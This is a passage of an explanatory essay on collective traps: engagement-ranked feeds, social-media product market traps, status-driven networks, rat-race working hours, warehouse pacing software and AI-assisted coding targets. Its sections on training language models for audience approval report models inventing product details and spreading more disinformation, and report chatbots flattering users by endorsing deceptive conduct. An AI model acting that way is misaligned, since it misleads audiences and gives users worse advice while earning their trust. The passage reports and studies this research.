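None of the figures in the last column is distinguishable from zero, even though that half of the experiment had three times as many people. The last row suggests why. The algorithm promoted conservative content, especially posts by political activists, and some newcomers to it started following those activists. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had picked up there, so their chronological feed still showed posts from those accounts.

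This is an example of hysteresis, where undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. It matters for the Meta experiments, which mostly took something away from people who had been using ranked feeds for years. It also matters for the claim about a harmful equilibrium, because removing a bad ranking might not restore people's earlier opinions. The evidence is still thin. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who seek out that setting may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The concern is that a ranking formula changed opinions without anyone openly choosing that outcome, since a move towards conservative opinions is no more harmful in itself than a move towards liberal ones.

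Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility to the other party. Researchers can reduce that hostility a little with feeds designed for the purpose. Beckwith, summarising a 2025 experiment on X for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that reordering hostile political posts changed people's feelings about the opposing party within days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest test so far, with 9,386 participants. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of five groups, while a control group kept the normal feeds. One of the five rankings promoted posts showing compassion or curiosity, and another added news from 95 credible outlets.

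The average gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is small, but it would reverse about two and a half years of growth in the United States, where the gap has been widening by about 0.6 points a year. Trust in other people rose slightly. Well-being, empathy for opponents and support for political violence did not change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even in the group that received extra news.

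However, users of the new feeds reported slightly fewer good experiences, mainly in the group with added news and in another that saw posts contradicting stereotypes about the two parties. In the Bluesky experiment, by contrast, people enjoyed the calmer feed more than the engagement feed after the election. A likely reason is that the Bluesky feed mostly made some accounts less prominent, whereas the rankings for those two groups inserted posts from strangers, sometimes in place of posts people valued.

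The effect on the companies' own measure was tiny. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. The result for X suggests that the company was not getting the most engagement it could. If a less divisive feed barely reduces engagement, then competition does not explain why companies keep the divisive one. That counts against treating these feeds as an equilibrium that no company can leave without losing out to competitors, at least for hostile political content. The extension worked only on desktop computers, though, and a few seconds a day might matter to a company with billions of users.

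### Mood and well-being

Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's tweets made people angrier as they read them, but that doesn't mean they were less happy in general. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching feeds in either direction didn't measurably change well-being, and Stray and colleagues found no change after months of altered feeds.

Leaving a platform altogether makes people feel slightly better. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The control group deactivated for the first week only. On a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, those who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations more than the control group, and those who stayed off Instagram by 0.04. An improvement of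 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The benefit may be smaller outside an election campaign.

Deactivating an account removes the feed's ranking, the friends, the photographs and the hours spent all at once, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from optimising engagement. Someone who leaves Instagram might feel better because they sleep more, for example. The product as a whole seems to affect mood slightly, but nobody has yet shown that ranking the same product's feed differently would change that effect much.

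### What an individual trial can miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people. The participants still lived among people with ordinary feeds, and still read journalists and voted for politicians who had those feeds in mind.

Suppose engagement ranking has made a platform's posts 10 points angrier, on an invented scale, than they would be without it. Two of those points come from the software selecting the angriest posts available. The other eight come from writers who have learned that anger gets readers. A trial that moves one user to a chronological feed removes the two points but leaves the eight, because the user still sees posts by the same writers. The researchers would correctly report a two-point effect, but anyone who took that for the total effect of engagement ranking would underestimate it by a factor of five.

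Stray and colleagues give similar reasons for thinking their result is an underestimate. People who are less hostile share less hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds, and a platform-wide change would give creators a reason to write differently. The researchers think the effects on individuals had probably settled, since users generally take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a longer trial of the same kind might add little. Measuring the wider effects would require a trial on whole communities or a change by a platform itself.

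The eight points in the example are invented, however. Effects across a society might be large or close to nothing, and a trial that could not have detected them is no evidence either way. People also have families, jobs and other sources of news, and most rarely see or share the worst material, both of which work against feeds having much influence. The available trials provide good evidence that engagement ranking reliably changes what people see, which is the first step in the claim that optimisation harms a society. They find modest changes in how people see their opponents, and little change in lasting hostility or happiness. Anyone who thinks the total harm is large has to rely mainly on effects that these trials do not measure.

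### Training a language model on approval

A language model can write new posts, whereas a feed can only choose among those that people have written. A developer can train the model on whatever an audience prefers, and Christiano's example of winning Bob's vote by trial and error is a fair description of that training.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience in three tasks: advertising a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. For each item, the model wrote two messages. An audience of 20 people, all simulated by another language model, gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stick to the truth.

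Another AI model checked the messages for false or harmful content. The next table gives results for the second version of the training. "Share won" is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Share won | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
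| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report the Qwen result on social media as 188.6% more disinformation for 7.5% more engagement. Both figures are correct, but the first is a rise from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Their other headline comparisons are less reliable because they combine results from different training runs. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales comes from the first version of the training, in which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, but the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation they set beside it comes from the second.

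The direction of the results is still fairly consistent. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and faults rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and fault. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often and spread less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won almost no extra customers. Success therefore did not always require more deception, and some of the deception seems to have been a by-product of training and to have benefited nobody.

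A model can learn to invent details without anything resembling a plan to deceive. In one example, an untrained model and a trained one were each asked to sell a watch case. The untrained model did not mention the material. The trained model praised the case's soft, flexible silicone, although silicone did not appear in the product description. A specific detail makes a better advertisement, and an audience that can see only the advertisement cannot know that the detail is invented.

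The experiment's main weakness is its simulated audience. The shoppers never receive the watch case, so they cannot return it, complain or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou did check one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That confirms that the messages appeal to humans, but these people did not receive a product either. The experiment also did not include a market in which honest sellers lose business and have to copy the dishonest ones. El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", and their results show why a seller might start one. Whether others would have to follow depends on how quickly people find out that they were misled. They would find out once they received a watch case, but they might never learn that a political claim was false.

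### Flattery and companionship

The same problem can occur in private conversations with chatbots. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings will learn to agree. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

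The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The signals a company would normally collect therefore favoured the model that gave worse advice. This makes flattery harder to correct than a feed full of angry posts, which some users complain about.

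The experiments measured what people intended to do after a short exchange, so "dependence" in the title means a greater willingness to come back. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation, even though the experiment was randomised. Heavy use may cause loneliness, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

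*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI has not replaced human company for most of them. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether the lonely users were lonely before they began. A chatbot might comfort someone who was already lonely, give them a reason to stop looking for friends, or both. Only an experiment that assigned AI companions at random and lasted for months could distinguish these effects.

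## Why people stay in arrangements they would rather end

People who use TikTok may still prefer that it did not exist. Keeping an account that is free to close shows only that someone prefers using TikTok to giving it up while everyone else carries on. A *product market trap* is a product whose active users would prefer that it did not exist, even though each gains by using it while others do. The term comes from *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), an *American Economic Review* article about an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

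### The cost of being the only one to leave

The argument uses three quantities. A person's *individual surplus* is how much better off they are with the product than without it while others keep using it. Their *product market surplus* is how much better off they are with the product than if nobody had it. *Non-user utility* is how well they would do without the product while others use it, counting a world where nobody has it as zero. The three fit together as follows:

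individual surplus = product market surplus − non-user utility

Economists usually assume that a product has no effect on people who don't use it. Non-user utility is then zero, and the individual surplus equals the product market surplus. But if it hurts to go without something that others have, the individual surplus overstates the product's worth, because part of it is relief at not missing out. In a trap, the individual surplus is positive but the product market surplus is negative.

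The fullest account of the experiment is an earlier version of the article, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024). The researchers surveyed 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users in July 2023, then 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users later that summer. They asked the users to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks, in three steps:

1. The student leaves and other students stay.
2. The student leaves after the researchers have offered money to all the other participating students at the university to leave too.
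3. The student decides for everybody. Either all the participating students leave, including the one deciding, or nobody does.

At each step, students chose between leaving the app and staying on it at different prices, until the researchers knew their valuation to within $20. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and students would get it only if they had already accepted a lower price. Asking for more than the app was worth to them could not raise the payment and might lose them the deal, so they had a reason to answer honestly. In step 3, students could also give up money to have everyone leave. The researchers said they would pay the other students just enough to make up for losing the app, so that nobody had to worry about harming them.

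In the table, a positive figure is the average payment students wanted, and a negative one is what they would have paid.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves, others stay | $55 | $47 |
| User leaves, others also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves, users' valuation | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone leaves, non-users' valuation | −$65 | −$39 |

The researchers' later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), adapts its charts from the published article and gives the same averages for users. A university press statement, Donaldson's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, gives $59 and $28 for TikTok, which come from an early draft.

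For TikTok, the individual surplus is $55 and the product market surplus is −$24, so non-user utility must be −$79. Being the one student off TikTok while the others are on it therefore costs about $79 over four weeks. The same calculation for Instagram gives a cost of $53. Non-users provide a rough check, because they already live without the app while others use it. They would pay $65 to have everyone leave TikTok, which is reasonably close to $79, given that people who mind missing out less are more likely to stay off.

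The averages don't show how much users disagreed. Without any payment, 60% of TikTok users chose to have everyone leave, but only 46% of Instagram users did, and the median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 to accept it. The World Happiness Report (2026) concludes that many users would be better off if these platforms did not exist. That is a fair conclusion, but the experiment doesn't show that it holds for most Instagram users.

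### How far to trust the valuations

The questions themselves may push people towards saying they would pay to shut things down. To check this, the researchers asked the same questions of 272 users of map and navigation apps, since nobody feels left out for not using them. These users put a positive value on the apps in both step 1 and step 3, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. The valuation still fell between the two steps, but by significantly less than for Instagram. Some of the $53, and probably some of the $79, may therefore reflect a general dislike of technology companies or of other people looking at their phones.

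The sample is a bigger problem, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to join a study that might require them to deactivate. Those who refused probably liked the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. The figure for both groups combined is about 47%, so the selection exaggerates the discontent but doesn't account for all of it. The respondents were also students, mostly women, and the results may not hold for teenagers or people in their forties.

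The mass deactivation never happened either, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up and no university came near that. Participants in the Instagram survey gave it a 45% chance of going ahead, on average. Those who thought it more likely were no keener to keep Instagram, which suggests that doubts about the deactivation did not produce the result. But the figures for steps 2 and 3 are all guesses by people who had never seen their whole campus leave an app.

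Some TikTok users who chose to have everyone leave the platform for four weeks may have wanted only a break, not its abolition. Although 60% had just made that choice, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok.

### Whether a joint exit would last

An agreement to go home on time lasted by itself in one version of the office example but needed enforcing in the harder version. The student valuations are detailed enough to suggest which version TikTok resembles. In the next table, a student's position is zero when nobody at the university uses TikTok, and the other positions are calculated from the average valuations.

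| | Other students on TikTok | Other students off TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| This student on TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| This student off TikTok | −$79 | $0 |

The average student is better off on TikTok in both columns, by $55 in the first and $39 in the second. Everyone therefore joins and ends up at −$24, when they could all have had zero by staying off. This case is harder than the office because each student would be tempted to go back after a joint exit, so Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that helping people to leave at the same time would be enough.

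However, the $39 may be too high, because TikTok users' answers in step 2 leaned towards the first price they saw. The estimate is also based on a scenario in which only one university leaves and the rest of the world keeps making videos. The researchers suggest that students might enjoy being among the few on campus who still know the latest trends. If a whole country left, there would be far fewer trends to know about, so the temptation to return should be weaker, although a larger exit would be harder to arrange.

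The share of student TikTok users who would leave without being paid rose from 8% when other students stayed to 28% when the researchers asked the others to leave too. For Instagram, it rose from 14% to 31%. Other students were apparently the main reason almost a fifth of users stayed, and those users would have no reason to go back if the others stayed away.

### How a network that people dislike can grow

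*Bad Networks*, a theoretical article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, offers an explanation of why people join a disliked platform while it is still small. The model, by University of New South Wales economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton, has two kinds of people, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*. "Instigators" join early because they gain attention and status. "Resistors" dislike the platform but join once enough others have, because staying away has become the worse option.

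An invented example shows how this can work. A school year has 101 pupils. A pupil on the platform loses 0.2 points for every other pupil on it, through the effort of keeping up, while a pupil off it loses 0.6 points for every pupil on it, through missed jokes and invitations. Apart from these effects, being on the platform is worth 30 points each to ten instigators, −2 each to thirty mild resistors and −10 each to sixty-one strong resistors.

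| Other pupils on the platform | Mild resistor joins / stays off | Strong resistor joins / stays off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 / 0 | −10 / 0 |
| 10 | −4 / −6 | −12 / −6 |
| 40 | −10 / −24 | −18 / −24 |
| 100 | −22 / −60 | −30 / −60 |

The ten instigators join first. The mild resistors follow, because they would now lose 6 points by staying off but only 4 by joining. With forty pupils on the platform, the strong resistors join too. The instigators have then gained a total of 100 points and the other 91 pupils have lost a total of 2,490, but anyone who left alone would drop to −60.

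The outcome depends on how much pupils lose by staying off the platform. If they lost 0.3 points for each pupil on it, instead of 0.6, the mild resistors would lose 3 points by staying off and 4 by joining, so the platform would never grow past its first ten users. A company funded by advertising could therefore gain 91 users by making it worse to be off the platform, without improving the product.

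In *Bad Networks*, the company does this by intensifying competition for status, for example by displaying likes and follower counts. The competition makes the network larger but leaves users worse off as a group, since one person can rise in the ranking only if another falls. Instagram tested hiding like counts between 2019 and 2021, saying it wanted the app to be less of a competition. Other research found that people felt less lonely and had fewer negative feelings without visible likes. Instagram then made hiding them optional, which fits the theory, though the company may have had other reasons. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows texts from Android phones in green bubbles. This may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't have one, without making the phone any better.

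Taxing people by the amount of harm they do to others, the usual remedy in such cases, would not get pupils in the school to leave the platform. Once everyone is on it, one pupil's use takes 0.2 points from each of the other hundred, so the tax would be 20. A strong resistor who stays and pays the tax ends up at −50, which is still better than the −60 from leaving while everyone else stays.

A tax above 30 points would make the strong resistors leave, which would make absence less painful for the mild resistors, who would follow. After that, a tax of just over 2 points would keep everyone but the instigators away. It would also have stopped the platform from spreading in the first place. The economists suggest that an established bad network may need a very high tax or an outright ban. They also count age limits, such as Australia's for under-16s, as a way to remove the instigators from a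 group.

*Bad Networks* is a model, so it shows only that a harmful network can grow and last among people who understand their own interests. The same reasoning could apply to other goods that people buy to keep up with each other, and to workplaces where people compete by working long hours. In a survey of 500 Americans by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. No money depended on these answers, and wanting less frequent releases is a much milder complaint than wanting the product gone.

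### Habit and weak self-control

People may also keep using an app they dislike because they open it without thinking or can't resist it. Donaldson's statement that people stay on these platforms because leaving is worse, "not because they are addicted", is too strong, at least for TikTok.

Students' valuations depended heavily on whether others left too, which habit or weak self-control alone would not explain. Step 1 could not record a negative price, so it missed anyone who would have paid to be locked out of their own account, as a person with weak self-control might. To allow for this, Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that every user who wanted no payment in step 1 would have paid $210, the most extreme value on their scale. On that assumption, the average price for leaving TikTok on one's own fell from $55 to $38, but being left out would still cost $62.

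But other answers in the same survey point to habit and self-control. The researchers asked users who wanted a world without the app why they still used it. For Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%. The students also ranked three outcomes: leaving by themselves, everyone leaving and nobody leaving. Everyone leaving was the most popular first choice, but about a third of TikTok users put leaving by themselves first. They could do that today whatever other people do, so a trap can't explain why they stay.

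If leaving a platform while others stay were painful enough to explain the $79, people who did it should feel worse. Yet people who left Facebook or Instagram in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues felt slightly better, although that study did not cover TikTok. People may miss things but gain more in sleep and free time, or they may overestimate how much they will miss. A mistaken fear of missing out can keep people on a platform just as well as a justified one, but anyone who tries leaving can discover the mistake without waiting for others to leave.

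These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if everyone left together.

| Why people stay | What leaving together adds | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Missing out hurts, and an app without friends is no use | It removes the reason to stay | People stay away by themselves |
| Missing out hurts, but an app without friends is still attractive | It removes the harm | People drift back unless a rule stops them |
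| Habit | Little, since leaving alone would also break it | People stay away once the habit fades |
| Weak self-control | Little, unless it puts the app out of reach | People return as soon as they can |
| They overestimate what they would miss | It gets people to try leaving | Many stay away, even if others return |

A direct test would have a large group leave for some months and then let its members return if they wished. Bursztyn and colleagues leave open whether such a group would stay away. There is good evidence that many students would choose to leave together, but only indirect evidence that they would come back, as they would have to for the arrangement to be stable.

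### Where people go when they leave together

A TikTok ban that seemed likely to take effect in January 2025 let researchers study a much larger exit. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27, recruited about two weeks before the deadline. The researchers asked each participant how much money they would want for giving up one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) for four weeks. Participants answered for three situations: TikTok stays, TikTok stays but the participant has to leave it, and the government bans TikTok for everyone. On average, they put the chance of a ban at 46%.

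Participants valued other apps more without TikTok, especially if everyone else lost it too. If only the participant left TikTok, the share who valued Instagram more than before exceeded the share who valued it less by 14 percentage points. Under a ban, the difference was 48 points. For Snapchat, which people use mainly to message friends, leaving individually made almost no difference, but a ban produced a gap of 15 points. Snapchat becomes more useful under a ban because friends spend more time there, which doesn't happen when only one person leaves TikTok. For YouTube, the more important change was that video creators would move there.

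The researchers also studied a real but partial joint exit. More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, almost 11% of the total, limited themselves to an hour a day on TikTok and Instagram for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. Earlier studies of people who left alone found increases of 0.9 to 4.1 minutes. The study had no control group, so something else at the university could have caused part of the increase. Bursztyn founded and part-owns a company that supplied data for the study.

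These results suggest that a single platform is easier to leave than social media as a whole. If everyone left TikTok together, fewer people would miss it, but users would move to another app, and people would then lose more by staying off it. This might still be an improvement, because messaging friends on Snapchat may involve less competition for status. But if the next app also displays likes and follower counts, the same people could soon be in the same position.

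### Separate AI agents and shared resources

Leaving together requires a joint decision, which takes time and trust. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, could in principle negotiate such decisions in seconds. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well agents do this when several people share something scarce. They compared giving each person their own agent with using a single agent for everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five leading models.

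The table gives results for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in three of the settings. Agents in teams could message each other. Scores in the first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value. The third row gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | One agent per person | One shared agent |
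|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers with too little time to add every fix before a release | 81% | 92% |
| Patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

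Most of the losses Paliskara and colleagues describe have little to do with conflicting interests, although the situation resembles a trap, since everyone has their own representative and the group does worse. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it often had not arrived by the time that agent paid.

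Simple repairs worked well in several cases. Clearer instructions raised the clinic teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's. Telling the programmers' agents which fixes mattered most, and putting one agent in charge, raised their score to 97%. These agents mostly needed better information and a leader, whereas participants in a real trap already understand the situation and still gain nothing by changing what they do.

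The experiment did not test whether people would give up their own agents for a shared one, and some would have good reason to refuse. In the programming test, the shared agent almost always put the most valuable fixes first, so the person with the least valuable fix could expect to miss the release. That person might do better with their own agent, and if enough people reasoned the same way, the group would be back to separate agents. An employer could require everyone to use the shared agent, but strangers booking appointments at the same clinic have no common employer.

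## Efficiency targets and pressure to produce more

Having the same employer does not always get people out of a trap, because employers also compete with each other. Many junior lawyers at large law firms would like to work less, but a firm that offered them shorter hours when its competitors did not could easily lose money.

### Long hours as a signal

The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). Workers in his model choose between assembly lines that run at different speeds. Employers can't tell how able each worker is, so the people on a line share its output equally. Able workers find speed easier to bear, and they choose a faster line than they would like to avoid sharing output with less able colleagues.

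The same reasoning applies to hours. Suppose an able worker produces 100 points a week and an ordinary worker 80, and three workers in ten are able. For simplicity, suppose also that hours beyond 40 produce nothing. The tiredness from each extra hour is equivalent to losing 1 point of pay for an able worker and 2 for an ordinary worker. Firms pay 100 points to anyone who works 50 hours and 80 to anyone who works 40. Able workers choose 50 hours, which leaves them with 90 points after subtracting 10 for tiredness. Ordinary workers would end up with 80 either way, so they have no reason to stay late.

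A firm that paid 100 points for 45 hours would attract everybody, including ordinary workers, who would now keep 90. It would then pay 100 to workers who produce 86 on average. A firm that paid 86 for 40 hours would attract only ordinary workers, because able ones already keep 90. Neither offer is profitable, so the long hours continue.

A law that limited everyone to 40 hours would end the long hours. Firms would pay everyone 86, so ordinary workers would gain 6 points each and able workers would lose 4. In a group of seven ordinary and three able workers, the gains total 42 and the losses 12. The long hours count as harmful because the winners could compensate the losers. But able workers would oppose the law unless they actually received the compensation.

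Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for this pattern in two large American law firms. Partners share a firm's income, so they want to promote associates (salaried junior lawyers) who will keep working hard afterwards. They cannot observe this willingness directly, so they use the hours an associate bills to clients as a sign of it. The researchers asked associates to choose between a 5% raise for the same hours, 5% fewer hours for the same salary, and an increase in both salary and hours. About two-thirds chose fewer hours.

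An associate who works fewer hours while colleagues do not looks like someone who would put in little effort as a partner. A firm that advertised shorter hours would attract people who planned to put in little effort, and its partners would have to share their income with them.

Two firms are a small sample, and people in many jobs say they would like to work less. Billed hours also bring in fees, unlike the wasted hours in the example. But differences in lawyers' hours by age and location fit the theory. In American data, young lawyers in large cities, where they have more rivals, worked about 50 hours a week, compared with 48 elsewhere. Middle-aged male lawyers, most of whom no longer need to win promotion, worked similar hours in large cities and elsewhere.

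### Work paced by software

In many warehouses, software sets the pace of work, even though workers formally choose their own hours. It assigns tasks, times them and flags slow workers for discipline, a practice known as algorithmic management.

The most detailed account of Amazon's targets comes from a critic, Senator Bernie Sanders, whose staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained some internal documents for the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). Workers described hourly targets, which reached 600 envelopes in one packing job, or one every six seconds. Software also tracked the average time between scans, and one worker said that stretching or going to the toilet counted against that average. Amazon separately measured time away from the task.

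Amazon denies having fixed quotas and says its expectations reflect what the team at each site achieves in a given week. It also told the committee that its system flags the slowest 5% of workers in some jobs. Both practices make the standard relative. If everyone on a shift works 10% faster, the expectation rises with them, and somebody is still in the slowest 5%. In 2020 the company wrote up flagged workers only if they were also working at less than half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies, but if it does, it would protect most slow workers.

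The committee's strongest evidence about injuries is Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study. In early 2020, because of the pandemic, the company stopped disciplining people for slowness and allowed unlimited unpaid leave, and injury rates fell to 40% below their 2019 level. The Soteria team analysed records on about 423,000 employees and concluded that both policies had helped. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly. The team asked to keep the policies, but senior leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity.

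These findings are less conclusive than they look. The pandemic also changed orders, staffing and people's willingness to visit a clinic. A worker whose back already hurts may slow down, be written up and only then report the injury, in which case the write-up did not cause the injury. Amazon says its own economists found the study flawed. It also says a judge in Washington state ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous.

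Amazon also points out that its recorded injury rate in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. But the company attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, which doesn't require anyone to work faster, so these figures don't show whether working faster causes injuries.

The two sides also use different comparisons. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses. Amazon compares itself with employers of more than 1,000 people. In its figures for 2025, it reports a 43% fall in its global recorded injury rate over six years. The rate could still be high, but the fall counts against the idea that these warehouses are stuck in a bad state, if the records are accurate. The committee suspects that on-site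 first-aid clinics keep some injuries out of the records, which Amazon denies.

An independent study, *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024), found that warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, and traced part of the increase to a faster pace. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). At a site that used to have 10 severe and 50 non-severe injuries a year, those percentages would mean 4 fewer severe injuries and about 39 more non-severe ones. A company that counted only severe injuries would consider the robots a success.

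### More code and its value

Software companies have also begun to set output targets for AI-assisted work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

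Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against people splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. Developers also produced about twice as many new features. They worked roughly one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The order itself had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output at least about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. Conditions at the company were also unusually good, with no limit on spending for AI tools.

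The downside appeared in code review, which did not count towards the target. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Such problems are to be expected when an employer rewards only some tasks.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

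The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Their data do not cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, and these problems could take years to show. If AI reviewers are as good as the people they replaced, the company has simply saved its staff some work.

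More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work by themselves.

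| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because each later stage also needs human effort, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how well one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, one could not replace the other at all. A simplified version with one stage shows what 0.25 implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

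output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1, output rises by 24% when X rises to 2.8, and by only 26% even if X rises without limit. Beyond that point, more code adds almost nothing to output until somebody speeds up the human part, by hiring people or letting AI do it. The company that moved its reviews to AI was removing this kind of bottleneck, so the 30% figure for the gain in releases could be out of date fairly soon.

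Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of them in the first three months after launch did not. The share of apps that failed to attract even a modest audience rose. If users' attention is limited, developers may be working harder to compete for the same amount of it, much as able workers stay late to compete for shares of the same total pay. Alternatively, users may just need time to find the good apps. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies make for their own use.

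In customer service, speed and quality have risen together. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which an AI assistant helped staff answer customers. Service became faster, customers gave higher ratings, and they did not return with the same problem noticeably more often. But the best staff responded more slowly when they used the assistant while handling several chats at once, and their customers returned more often. A manager who looked only at the average results would have missed this, and requiring everyone to use the tool would have made the best staff's service worse.

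### Whether AI shortens the working day

A worker who finishes a task sooner can do more work or stop earlier. Harvard Business Review's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026) describes a company where employees did more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying the 200-person American technology company, which did not require anyone to use AI. Employees who used it took on tasks that someone else would once have done, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several tasks running at once.

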